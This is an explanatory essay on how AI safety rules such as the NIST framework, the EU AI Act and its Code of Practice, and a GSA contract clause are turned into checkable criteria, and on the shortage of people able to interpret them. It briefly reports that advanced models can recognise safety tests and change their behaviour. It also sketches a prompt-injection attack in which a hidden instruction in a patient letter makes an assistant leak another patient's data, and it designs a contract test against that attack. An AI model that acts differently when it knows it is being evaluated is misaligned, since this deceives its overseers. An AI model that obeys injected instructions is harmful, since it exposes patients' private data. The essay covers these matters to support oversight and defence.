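# Interpretive Capacity as a Bottleneck in AI Safety Rules

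## How a written AI safety rule becomes something that can be checked

AI safety rules set out how developers should keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and are written by governments, standards bodies or AI companies. Most of them are worded generally. A typical one is a company's promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Nobody can check that promise until somebody specifies which capabilities to test, how well a model has to do at them to count as dangerous, and who looks at the results. Interpretive capacity is an organisation's ability to turn a general rule into specific requirements like these, and then to judge whether a particular AI system or company meets them. One argument in AI governance is that too few people can do this work, and that the shortage limits what the rules achieve.

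### Four kinds of rule

The risk a company takes by ignoring a rule depends on the kind of rule. A voluntary framework is a published set of practices or commitments that no law requires a company to follow. The best-known American one is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. NIST wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern (decide who in the organisation answers for AI risk), Map (work out what the system is for and whom it could hurt), Measure (test and track the risks) and Manage (decide what to do about them).

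NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives companies a process to run, with no fixed list of controls, as arc42's *NIST AI RMF* points out. Each company chooses its own tests under the framework's Measure function and decides which scores would be cause for concern. NIST issues no certificate, so a company that says it follows the framework is judging its own work. The White House directed NIST to revise the framework in July 2025, according to the trade guide *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), and NIST was still working on the new version in 2026. Following the framework is voluntary, as are the safety commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

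A statute binds a company whether or not it has agreed, and the main one here is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55(1) for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most capable models. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The duty to evaluate models repeats the earlier testing promise with legal force but not much more detail.

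The detail is supposed to come from a technical standard, a document in which a standards body sets out agreed requirements or test methods. A harmonised standard is a European standard that specialist committees write at the Commission's request for a particular law. Once the EU has officially cited it, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

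Until such a standard exists, companies may rely on a code of practice under Article 55(2) of the Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is therefore voluntary but linked to a law. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, opens with a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. They wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

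### Five steps from text to judgement

| Step | Question still open | Who usually answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text: "test the model for dangerous capabilities before release" | What do the words cover? | Whoever drafted the rule, and later its readers |
| Criterion | Which capabilities, what threshold, which version of the model? | The company's safety staff, or a standards drafter |
| Obligation | Who has to act, and what happens if they do not? | Lawyers, procurement officers, legislators |
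| Evidence | What must the company show, and to whom? | Testers inside and outside the company, sometimes a regulator |
| Judgement | Has the company met the criterion? | The company, an auditor, a regulator, in the end a court |

The word "release" in a safety rule needs interpreting, even though it looks plain. If a company promises only to test a model before release, its promise doesn't cover a model that its own engineers use in-house for months. Signatories of the Code accept wider wording, under which they develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if they have found its risks acceptable. The difference matters because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, harm can arise even when a model never reaches an outside customer.

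A criterion is a statement specific enough that two competent people would usually agree whether a company has met it. The Code is fairly definite about capabilities. Signatories must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code is much looser about thresholds, which each company sets for itself. For each risk, the company defines "tiers" that must be measurable, depend on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A template from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has sample wording that companies can adapt. Its example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence starts from a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but two testers could still disagree about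 whether a model that needed one hint from a human had acted autonomously.

The rule also has to specify which version of a model it covers. Companies keep several versions of one model, some without the safety training and filters, and a version trained to refuse will probably do worse on a weapons test than the same model without that training. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute edition defines "model" as generally covering the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use.

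How hard the testers try matters about as much. Signatories commit to using "state-of-the-art" methods that draw out at least as much of a model's capability as a realistic misuser could, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Only somebody who follows the field can apply that definition, and the forefront will have moved by next year. Legislators did foresee a need for shared standards, and Article 66 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), tasks a board of member-state representatives with helping to develop "common criteria". Under the Code, though, the company that built a model still sets the thresholds for it.

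A criterion is binding only once someone is obliged to meet it. The obligation can be a contract term, a legal duty, or an internal control, which is a step in the company's procedures that staff cannot skip, such as a sign-off before launch. In the Code's example of internal controls, a board committee oversees the risk work, and a senior executive who does not also run research or product monitors it day to day. Legal duties are backed by fines, which for providers that break the Act intentionally or negligently can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm CMS in *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties*.

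Evidence for the testing promise starts with evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model or system does, such as a scored set of hacking tasks. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with all the results relevant to the risks, an account of how the testers ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples give a specialist at the AI Office some chance of telling whether a low score reflects an incapable model or a broken test. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders with only public information usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. No text specifies in advance how much of this would be enough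 for a given model.

Under the Code, the company first decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote. Independent outside evaluators normally test the model as well. But if the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified, it may proceed without them as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account. Presumably the drafters expected qualified people to be hard to find. The AI Office then assesses whether the company has complied with the Act, but only the interpretation of the Court of Justice of the European Union is binding, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025).

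An audit is an examination by an independent party, against stated criteria, that ends in a reported conclusion. People often use the word for any outside test, but a laboratory that reports a model's score on hacking tasks has done an evaluation. An auditor might use that score, but would also have to find out whether the company tested the right version, whether it did so before release, and whether anyone acted on the result. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for studying the company as well as the model.) Assurance is a broader term for giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim, by audit, certification or review. Brundage and colleagues propose four increasingly strong levels of assurance for AI. They place the best current practice at the first and consider the top two not yet feasible.

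### What signing the EU Code does for a company

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

A company that signs the Code gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission undertakes in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, while companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office also promised that it would initially treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This grace period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

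Signing the Code does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the objectives of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, the Commission could therefore find that a company that fully followed the Code had still broken the Act. A company can also withdraw its signature at any time, although its duties under the Act remain.

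A company that refuses to sign the Code has to prove compliance by other means. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code, so its lawyers and engineers end up interpreting the same phrases as a signatory's. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the credibility of the European rules depends on the AI Office's ability to turn the commitments into practice, in a statement quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

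### How a voluntary text gains force

A non-binding text can gain force when somebody with power over a company refers to it, as legislators did for the Code in Article 55(2) of the Act. The Act once offered a stronger route too, under which the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Future of Life Institute has this older wording online. *Article 56*, as amended in July 2026, no longer contains that option, but the Commission can still write its own common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

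Courts may come to use such texts in negligence cases, where a judge decides whether a company took reasonable care. Nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a business that deploys the most advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that a business could document its care in advance by relying on recognised independent audits. That is a prediction, and judges may disagree. Insurers have more direct influence because they can refuse cover, and some already exclude AI-related harm. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers the standardised data they need to price the risk. An insurer that does offer cover could make the policy conditional on an audit or adherence to a named framework.

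A contract is the simplest route. A hospital or ministry buying an AI system can write the NIST framework, which is otherwise voluntary, into the purchase agreement, and the supplier is then obliged to follow it. But a clause that requires only that the supplier "follow the NIST framework" is as general as the framework itself. The supplier can point to a risk policy and a quarterly meeting as evidence of compliance. The buyer can object that nobody tested the system for the buyer's intended use, and a judge will find nothing in the framework that settles the dispute.

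## What interpretive capacity is, and the argument that it limits AI safety rules

Interpretive capacity is an organisation's ability to work out what a rule requires and judge whether it has been met. If a buyer and a supplier disagree about what "follow the NIST framework" requires, for example, somebody has to work out which tests the clause calls for and whether the supplier ran them properly. A regulator loses this capacity when its only AI specialist resigns, even though its powers and rulebook stay the same. Capacity also varies in degree and by subject, so an agency may be good at judging medical software but unable to interpret a test of hacking ability.

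A lack of interpretive capacity is easy to confuse with other problems. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six oversight arrangements, and several had weaknesses that extra interpreters would not have fixed. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Anyone with statistical training could assess it, but the courts lack access to evidence because the maker treats its method as a trade secret. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some of the most advanced models before release, but it lacks the legal authority to make a company hand one over or to block a launch. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency know how to count centrifuges and have authority under a treaty, but acting on violations takes political will. The agency's board found Iran in breach only in June 2025, years after the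 violations, and any sanctions depend on the UN Security Council.

Interpretive capacity is one part of regulatory capacity, which covers everything a regulator needs. Budget is a separate part. Money pays for specialists, but an agency can have the funds and still find nobody suitable. Testing tools are also separate, because their limits remain however skilled the tester is. As Rost notes, an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one.

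### Why general words leave doubtful cases

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the general words in a rule have an "open texture". They have a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. His example, retold in *Closing the Loop* (2026), is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, a toy car or a tank on a war memorial. Hart thought the wording can't settle such cases and a judge has to use discretion.

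AI laws contain many words like this. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI. Both laws use "extensively" to mark which in-house use of a model they cover, but neither defines it. A model that every engineer uses all day presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether one that forty people run overnight on experiments does. Legislators could replace the word with a number of users, but then somebody would have to decide whether an automated agent working for one engineer counts as a user. More precise wording usually reduces the doubt, but it also moves some of it to the new wording.

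*Metis AI* (2026) connects Hart's idea with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a community's continuing practice, not the text alone, fixes what a rule means in a new case. AI regulators have little practice to go on yet. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) contrasts the AI Act with the EU's rules on medical devices, which also sort products into risk classes but build on decades of earlier regulation.

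### Talking with specialists and doing their work

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists about that work without being able to do it. This distinction helps describe what an interpreter has to know.

Suppose a company reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks. A regulator with interactional expertise would know to ask whether the company tested a version without safety training, and would understand the answer. But probably only someone who has built such tests would notice in the logs that the scoring program had marked correct answers as failures.

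Rost applies the distinction to AI. He argues that oversight today relies on interactional expertise, which becomes inadequate as models overtake the people overseeing them. His main evidence is that advanced models can recognise safety tests with accuracy approaching 80% and adjust their behaviour. This is a real problem, but more contributory expertise may not solve it, since people who build models could also be wrong about a model that behaves differently under test. Rost offers his findings as hypotheses. He rated all six cases himself, and the most capable models in his sample also have the weakest institutions around them (the companies' own voluntary commitments), so he can't tell whether the models' capability or the weak institutions cause the trouble.

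The distinction is more useful for deciding who needs which kind of expertise. A procurement officer who drafts a contract probably needs only interactional expertise. Someone who has to judge an evaluation needs contributory expertise in evaluation, though not in training models.

### The argument in four premises

Different writers have made parts of the argument that interpretive capacity limits what AI safety rules achieve. Put together, it has four premises:

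1. The texts leave decisive questions open.
2. Answering those questions takes technical, legal and auditing skill together.
3. People with that mix are scarce in the organisations that apply the rules.
4. More precise text, software or borrowed staff cannot replace these people soon without a loss of quality or independence.

If all four are true, organisations will apply many of the rules superficially, or in whatever way the regulated company prefers.

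### Open questions in the texts

Open texture can make it unclear whether a duty applies at all, not just what it requires in detail. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company has to reassess a model when the model's capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the company itself determines what is "material".

Schnitzer and colleagues studied how ordinary practitioners handle such terms, using an online questionnaire they built to lead a user through the AI Act's risk categories. They watched 11 employees of a large industrial company apply it to their own AI systems, and had 67 more use it alone. The observed users struggled with the definition of "AI system" and with "safety component", a term that can make a system high-risk and that EU machinery law defines differently. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. The European Commission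 has since published guidance on what an AI system is, but the guidance excludes some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and doesn't define that phrase.

People with legal training disagree too. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, had an AI model write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three legally trained annotators then scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.651. One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. Some of the disagreement came from individual annotators, since alpha rises to 0.786 without the two whose scores leaned furthest in opposite directions. Still, an article of the Act clearly falls some way short of a criterion that two competent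 people would usually apply the same way.

A lawyer might object that this vagueness is deliberate and sensibly divides the work between lawmakers and judges. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators use words like "reasonable" or "fair" to leave courts the discretion to decide case by case.

Judges have not yet begun to interpret these rules. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) analysed the Act's provisions on high-risk systems without any case law, because those provisions did not yet apply. Courts may never interpret a voluntary framework, and *Governance by Design* (2026) finds that NIST's framework has no structure with the authority to interpret it. Meanwhile, people interpret the texts for themselves. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined the notes that developers attach to their work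 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One developer had taken a figure for computing power from non-binding Commission guidelines, treated it as a threshold in the Act, and concluded that the rules for general-purpose models did not apply. So the objection explains why the texts are vague, but someone still has to interpret them before a court does.

### The mix of skills

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that classifying a system under the Act takes legal, technical and domain knowledge together. For example, one of their questions is whether any of 20 other EU product laws requires an outside body to assess the system, which can make it high-risk. To answer, a person has to know what those laws cover and what the system does inside the product. Nine of the study's participants named this question as a difficulty. Work on general-purpose models has needed a similar mix of knowledge.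 *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which matched existing test questions to the risks in the EU Code, used five researchers whose knowledge ranged from machine-learning evaluation to ethics and regulation.

Having five researchers is also the obvious reply to this premise, because nobody needs every skill if people can divide the work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems in use, counts at least ten roles in them. Auditors and subject experts each appear in 44.8% of the documents. The review cites an account of checking a radiology system, where a radiologist and a data scientist have to sit together for hours and read every case the AI got wrong.

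This objection is mostly right, and it is a reason to define interpretive capacity as something an organisation has. But dividing the work still requires both the radiologist and the data scientist, and each has to understand what the other is talking about, which is interactional expertise again. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a team needs the full mix of expertise and each member needs enough of it to work with the others. This makes a shortage easier to fix, because teaching a lawyer to talk with engineers is much quicker than finding a lawyer who is also an engineer and an auditor.

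### Who is scarce, and where

Marino and colleagues found very few people with expertise in the AI Act who were willing and able to do a long annotation job, so they widened their search to people with legal training in general. This is some evidence that such expertise is scarce, although an academic project is not the most attractive employer. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) reports that national authorities under the Act have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. AI developers often have the opposite gap. They can build a system but may not know how to assess it against legal requirements.

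One can object that the shortage is one of money, since plenty of capable people exist but work elsewhere. The companies that build advanced models employ many of the people who know best how to test them. Von Knebel observes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators have trouble recruiting specialists because private employers pay more.

The premise doesn't depend much on why the experts work elsewhere. If the only person who understands the test works for the company, the company's reading of the rule will probably prevail. But the objection does matter for the remedy. If a regulator could fill its vacancies by raising pay, its budget would be the limit. If the vacancies stayed open even at competitive pay, the skills themselves would be scarce, and the regulator would have to train people.

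### Possible substitutes

Some rules need little interpretation if they are well written. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) lists requirements that translate fairly well into technical controls, such as logging what a system does, limiting its access, or making it wait for approval. Requirements about fairness, proportionality or effects on society do not, because they depend on judgement in context. An AI safety rule can contain both kinds of requirement. For example, it might require a company to keep its test logs for a year, which needs little interpretation, and to make sure its tests are adequate, which needs a lot.

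Staff borrowed from consultancies or AI companies can supply the missing skills quickly, but they may also favor their employers' interests. The most serious objection to this premise is that software, which has no financial interest of its own, might supply those skills instead. In the AIReg-Bench study, the best AI model, which dates from 2025, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 extracts.

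One reply is that the models in that study judged short written extracts and did not have to find out whether the documentation was true. Another is that the tools people use have been less impressive. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them and judged them fit only for early orientation. One gave opposite answers about the same system depending on which AI model it ran on. But the newer model gave the correct answer, and models keep improving. This premise is the most likely of the four to become false, and whether it is true now depends a good deal on what "soon" means.

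### How more text can create more interpreting

Standards should reduce the need for interpretation, and standards bodies have published many of them. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in the Alan Turing Institute's database of AI standards. The number of distinct standards is lower, because the database lists some versions of the same standard separately. Three publishers (ISO/IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union) have each produced more than 50.

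A company that wants to follow a standard first has to pick one. IEEE, an engineers' association, has more than a dozen projects in its series on ethical design alone, and Schiff notes that IEEE offers no tool for choosing between them. Each standard refers to others, some of which a company must also follow, and those refer to still more. Departments within a company might also choose differently, with a risk team adopting the NIST framework while the data scientists follow a narrow technical test for bias, without anyone checking whether the two are compatible. Schiff expects this to cause confusion and "decision paralysis", with companies settling on whichever standard is easiest, most popular or most binding. He counted the standards but did not measure how common the paralysis is.

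The content of the standards is also a difficulty. Schiff distinguishes standards that set a result from those that prescribe a process. A numerical target is easier to test, but companies can game it, and it may miss what people cared about. A required process, such as an impact assessment, leaves room for context, but two companies can carry it out too differently to compare. Certifiers also have to decide what terms like "well-being" mean before they can certify anything. *The Translation Layer* (Sözen Esen, 2026) makes a similar point about audit frameworks, which it describes as layers between law and code that still need experts to work out what the regulator intended.

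A well-written standard can save a lot of work because its drafters answer a question once for everyone. But hundreds of overlapping standards can create work, since someone has to compare them before using any.

### Were the tests missing all along?

A competing explanation is that the technical knowledge needed to carry out the rules is missing. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper calling for more technical research and talent in AI governance, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could then do. They found requirements that nobody knew how to meet in full. The EU wanted developers to reduce bias in their data, but there was no generally accepted technical definition of fairness. Both the EU and the United States wanted to know about very large training runs, but there was no way to verify that one was taking place.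 The AI Act required state-of-the-art evaluations of the most capable models, but for many risks there were no evaluations at all.

If there were still no valid tests, hiring interpreters would achieve little. A skilled person could only report that nobody knows whether the company has complied, which is better than a false assurance.

Much has changed since 2024. The American executive order that the paper analysed is no longer in force, and the EU Code now gives companies much more detail on how to evaluate a model. According to Rost, the UK institute has publicly released its testing software, Inspect, and has documented models completing cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. Evaluators can therefore measure some dangerous capabilities that they had few ways to measure before. But a model that recognises when it is being tested creates a newer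 gap in the tools, which better-qualified staff alone would not close.

Reuel and colleagues asked for more tools and more people, and never treated the two as alternatives. That seems right, because legislators need technical specialists to tell them when a proposed requirement has no working test, and auditors need them to say which of the available tests are any good.

### Do vague frameworks work anyway?

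Another criticism is that the argument expects too much of a rule. A vague framework can still coordinate behaviour by giving companies a shared vocabulary and a list of what responsible developers do. Rost, otherwise a harsh critic of voluntary commitments, grants that the leading AI companies have invested more in safety than any law required. They have written evaluation protocols, formed teams that try to make the models misbehave, and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Several have delayed or restricted releases because of their own test results.

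That effect is real, though it's hard to know how much of it the frameworks caused, since companies also have reputations and customers to protect. The coordination is also limited. The companies have converged on setting thresholds for what counts as dangerous, but Rost cites METR's finding that their safety policies vary substantially and share no common threshold. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) warns that an organisation can know a framework well without meaningfully adopting it.

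Both views can be true. A vague text may lead a company to set up a testing team, which is worth having. Interpretive capacity becomes necessary when an outsider wants to know whether that team's tests were good enough, or when the company would rather not run them.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the one limit that holds down the total, so that relaxing any other limit achieves nothing. Take an invented example. An agency reviews AI models, and each review needs legal powers, access to the company's evidence, and qualified staff. Its powers allow 40 reviews a year, companies give it enough access for 25, and it has staff for 8. The number it completes is the smallest of the three:

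reviews completed = min(40, 25, 8) = 8

A new law that allowed 60 reviews would leave the total at 8. Hiring enough people for 5 more reviews would raise it to 13, and further hiring would help until the total reached 25, when access would become the limit. If companies gave access for only 5 reviews, the agency would complete 5, some of its staff would have nothing to review, and hiring more people would not raise the total.

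The example is simpler than real life in two ways. First, an agency may have to sign off on all 25 cases whatever its staffing. With staff for 8, it would review every case, but shallowly, with about a third of the expert time each one needs. Second, the limits affect each other. Kwon and Casper discuss a proposed American federal law that would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate. A specialist who knows what to ask for could turn that power into actual access, so one hire might relax two limits.

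Each limit should leave different traces:

| What limits the total | What an observer would see | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal powers | Reviewers find a failing and the agency cannot order a change | New powers |
| Access to evidence | Qualified staff wait for documents, or receive only summaries | Duties to disclose, inspection rights |
| Interpretive capacity | Complete files queue up, or the agency accepts the company's reading of a vague term because nobody can contest it | Hiring, training, clearer criteria |
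| Testing tools | Skilled teams with full access still cannot reach a firm conclusion | Research |
| Political will | The agency has a clear finding and the power to act, and does nothing | Pressure from legislators, courts or the public |

The best evidence would come from an agency that gained specialists while its powers and access stayed the same. If it then completed more reviews or found problems it used to miss, a shortage of specialists had been limiting it. The European Commission's AI Office offers the reverse test, a change in powers, now that the Commission can impose fines. If enforcement hardly changes while complete reports from companies pile up unread, that would suggest a shortage of people able to interpret them. A regulator could also give the same file to two reviewers and compare their conclusions, much as Marino and colleagues did with their annotators.

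Whether access or interpretive capacity is the tighter limit probably differs from rule to rule. California's law requires companies to send summaries of the risks from in-house use, but not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries. A new specialist in California would have little to examine, so access looks like the tighter limit there. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets detailed test reports and needs people who can interpret them.

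## Turning a voluntary framework into contract terms

A buyer can sometimes get evidence that a regulator has no power to demand. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a system until the supplier agrees to hand over its full test results. The hospital can also make a voluntary framework binding by writing it into the contract.

Such a contract also needs to state a remedy for breach, such as a right to stop paying or to end the contract. Courts usually award compensation for losses, but a hospital that discovers its supplier never ran the promised security tests may not have lost anything yet.

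In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) argued that the US government should use its purchasing this way. It was awarding more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and companies that change their practices to win federal work often extend the changes to their other customers. His precedent was cybersecurity, where federal contracts required suppliers to follow NIST's security controls. But he thought that before contracts could do the same with NIST's AI framework, NIST would have to revise it or write a new document with mandatory requirements and a way to assess them. Without such a document, each buyer has to write its own requirements.

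### One line of the NIST framework as a clause

Under one line of the framework's Measure function, an AI system's "security and resilience" should be "evaluated and documented". Suppose a hospital is buying an assistant that reads patients' letters, looks up their appointments and drafts replies. An attacker could write a letter with a hidden instruction to include another patient's details in the reply. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

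A clause that only required the supplier to align the assistant with the NIST framework would be weak, because very little might satisfy it. Mushahwar and Wagner (2026), in *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, describe visiting a stand at a legal technology fair that advertised "Responsible AI". They asked how the product enforced its data-handling policies, and the representative showed them a PDF of an ethics charter and a list of user logins. A supplier could offer the hospital similar documents as proof of alignment.

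A strong clause for the same line might have these terms:

- **Test.** Before the hospital accepts the assistant, and every three months afterwards, the supplier runs it on 300 letters that contain hidden instructions. The hospital chooses the letters and keeps them secret until the test.
- **Threshold.** The assistant fails if it reveals anything about a patient other than the sender, even once.
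- **Version.** The test uses an exact copy of the system that staff use, with the same model, instructions and filters, but with invented patients.
- **Inspection.** The hospital, or a tester it appoints, may read the full logs and repeat the test at five working days' notice.
- **Changes.** The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the model, and keeps the old one running while the hospital tests the new one.
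- **Remedy.** After a failure, the supplier disconnects the assistant from patient records the same day, and the hospital pays nothing until it passes with fresh letters. A second failure within a year lets the hospital end the contract and recover any fees it paid in advance.

The number of letters matters more than it seems to. If the assistant gave in to 1% of such letters, its chance of resisting all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. With 20 letters, which a lawyer working alone could easily write, the chance would be 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the hospital would probably accept a system that leaks. These figures assume that each letter has the same independent chance of succeeding and that real attackers would send similar letters.

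| Decision | What the drafter has to know | Who is likely to know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which attack to test | What the assistant can reach, and how attackers work | Security engineer |
| What counts as a failure | Which disclosures harm patients or break privacy law | Privacy lawyer, clinical staff |
| How many letters, and what score passes | Sampling statistics, and what current products can achieve | Evaluation specialist |
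| Which version to test | What besides the model changes the assistant's behaviour | Software engineer |
| What the hospital may inspect | Which logs would reveal a broken test, and what the supplier will call a trade secret | Evaluation specialist, contract lawyer |
| How much notice of changes | Who controls the model, and how long a new round of testing takes | Procurement officer, engineer |
| What happens after a failure | How long the hospital can manage without the assistant, and what a court would uphold | Hospital manager, contract lawyer |

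Mushahwar and Wagner use the term "translation tax" for what happens when these people don't work together. It falls on organisations whenever the people who write the rules cannot see the systems the rules are about.

The strong clause also has weaknesses. If no product can pass the test, the hospital will get no bids, or bids from suppliers who expect the hospital never to run it. The clause also covers much less than the line it came from. It deals with only one kind of attack and leaves out resilience, such as what happens to urgent letters when the assistant stops working. A drafter could keep the general sentence as well, to cover what the specific terms miss, but the two sides could still argue about what that sentence means.

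### What American federal agencies require

Federal agencies buy AI under memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). One of them, M-25-22 of April 2025, includes risk-management obligations, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). A December memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is more about political neutrality than safety, but it is a useful test of how well a principle keeps its meaning when it is turned into contract terms. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to ensure that their contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, required compliance with its "Unbiased AI Principles".

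The memorandum leaves much to the buyer's discretion. The trade site ExecutiveGov reported that agencies may ask a vendor about its model evaluations but should avoid making it disclose the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). How much a vendor can tell them depends on its place in the supply chain, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), so a firm reselling another company's model may have little to share. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticised OMB for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

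Someone with the authority to interpret the terms may lack the ability to do so. According to the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), only the department's contracting officers can say definitively how its instructions on the memorandum affect a contract. A contracting officer is a purchasing official and may never have seen an evaluation of a language model.

The closest federal equivalent of the hospital's clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through. Its clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026, after two rounds of public comment. Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause will remain a policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation.

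The GSA clause sets fairly specific terms for access and notice, which Zava (2026) reviews in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. Within seven days of identifying a change that makes the system materially less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must report the change, how it was evaluated and what harm was found.

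The clause is much less specific about what counts as passing. In the wording that Will quotes, the government may test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, but that list contains no scores. An agency can suspend use of the model at any time without having to prove a failure. Proving a breach, for example to justify ending the contract for cause, is harder without an agreed threshold. The GSA clause therefore solves much of the access problem but leaves each agency to work out what counts as a good result. Zava says that an evaluation window is of no use to a buyer without its own set of tests.

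Some of the clause's wording is also open to dispute. The final draft drops the list of "unbiased AI principles" found in earlier drafts but still lets agencies ask for documents and testing methods tied to those principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned in the same article that an administration with a political agenda could interpret this broadly.

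Suppliers helped shape the wording. By June 2026 the draft had gained an exception for trade secrets, a cap on what a contractor might owe for decommissioning, and a chance to correct problems before the government could terminate for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the value of the affected order. These protections are ordinary in commercial contracts, and the clause would achieve nothing if no supplier would sign it, but each protection also limits what a buyer can find out or recover.

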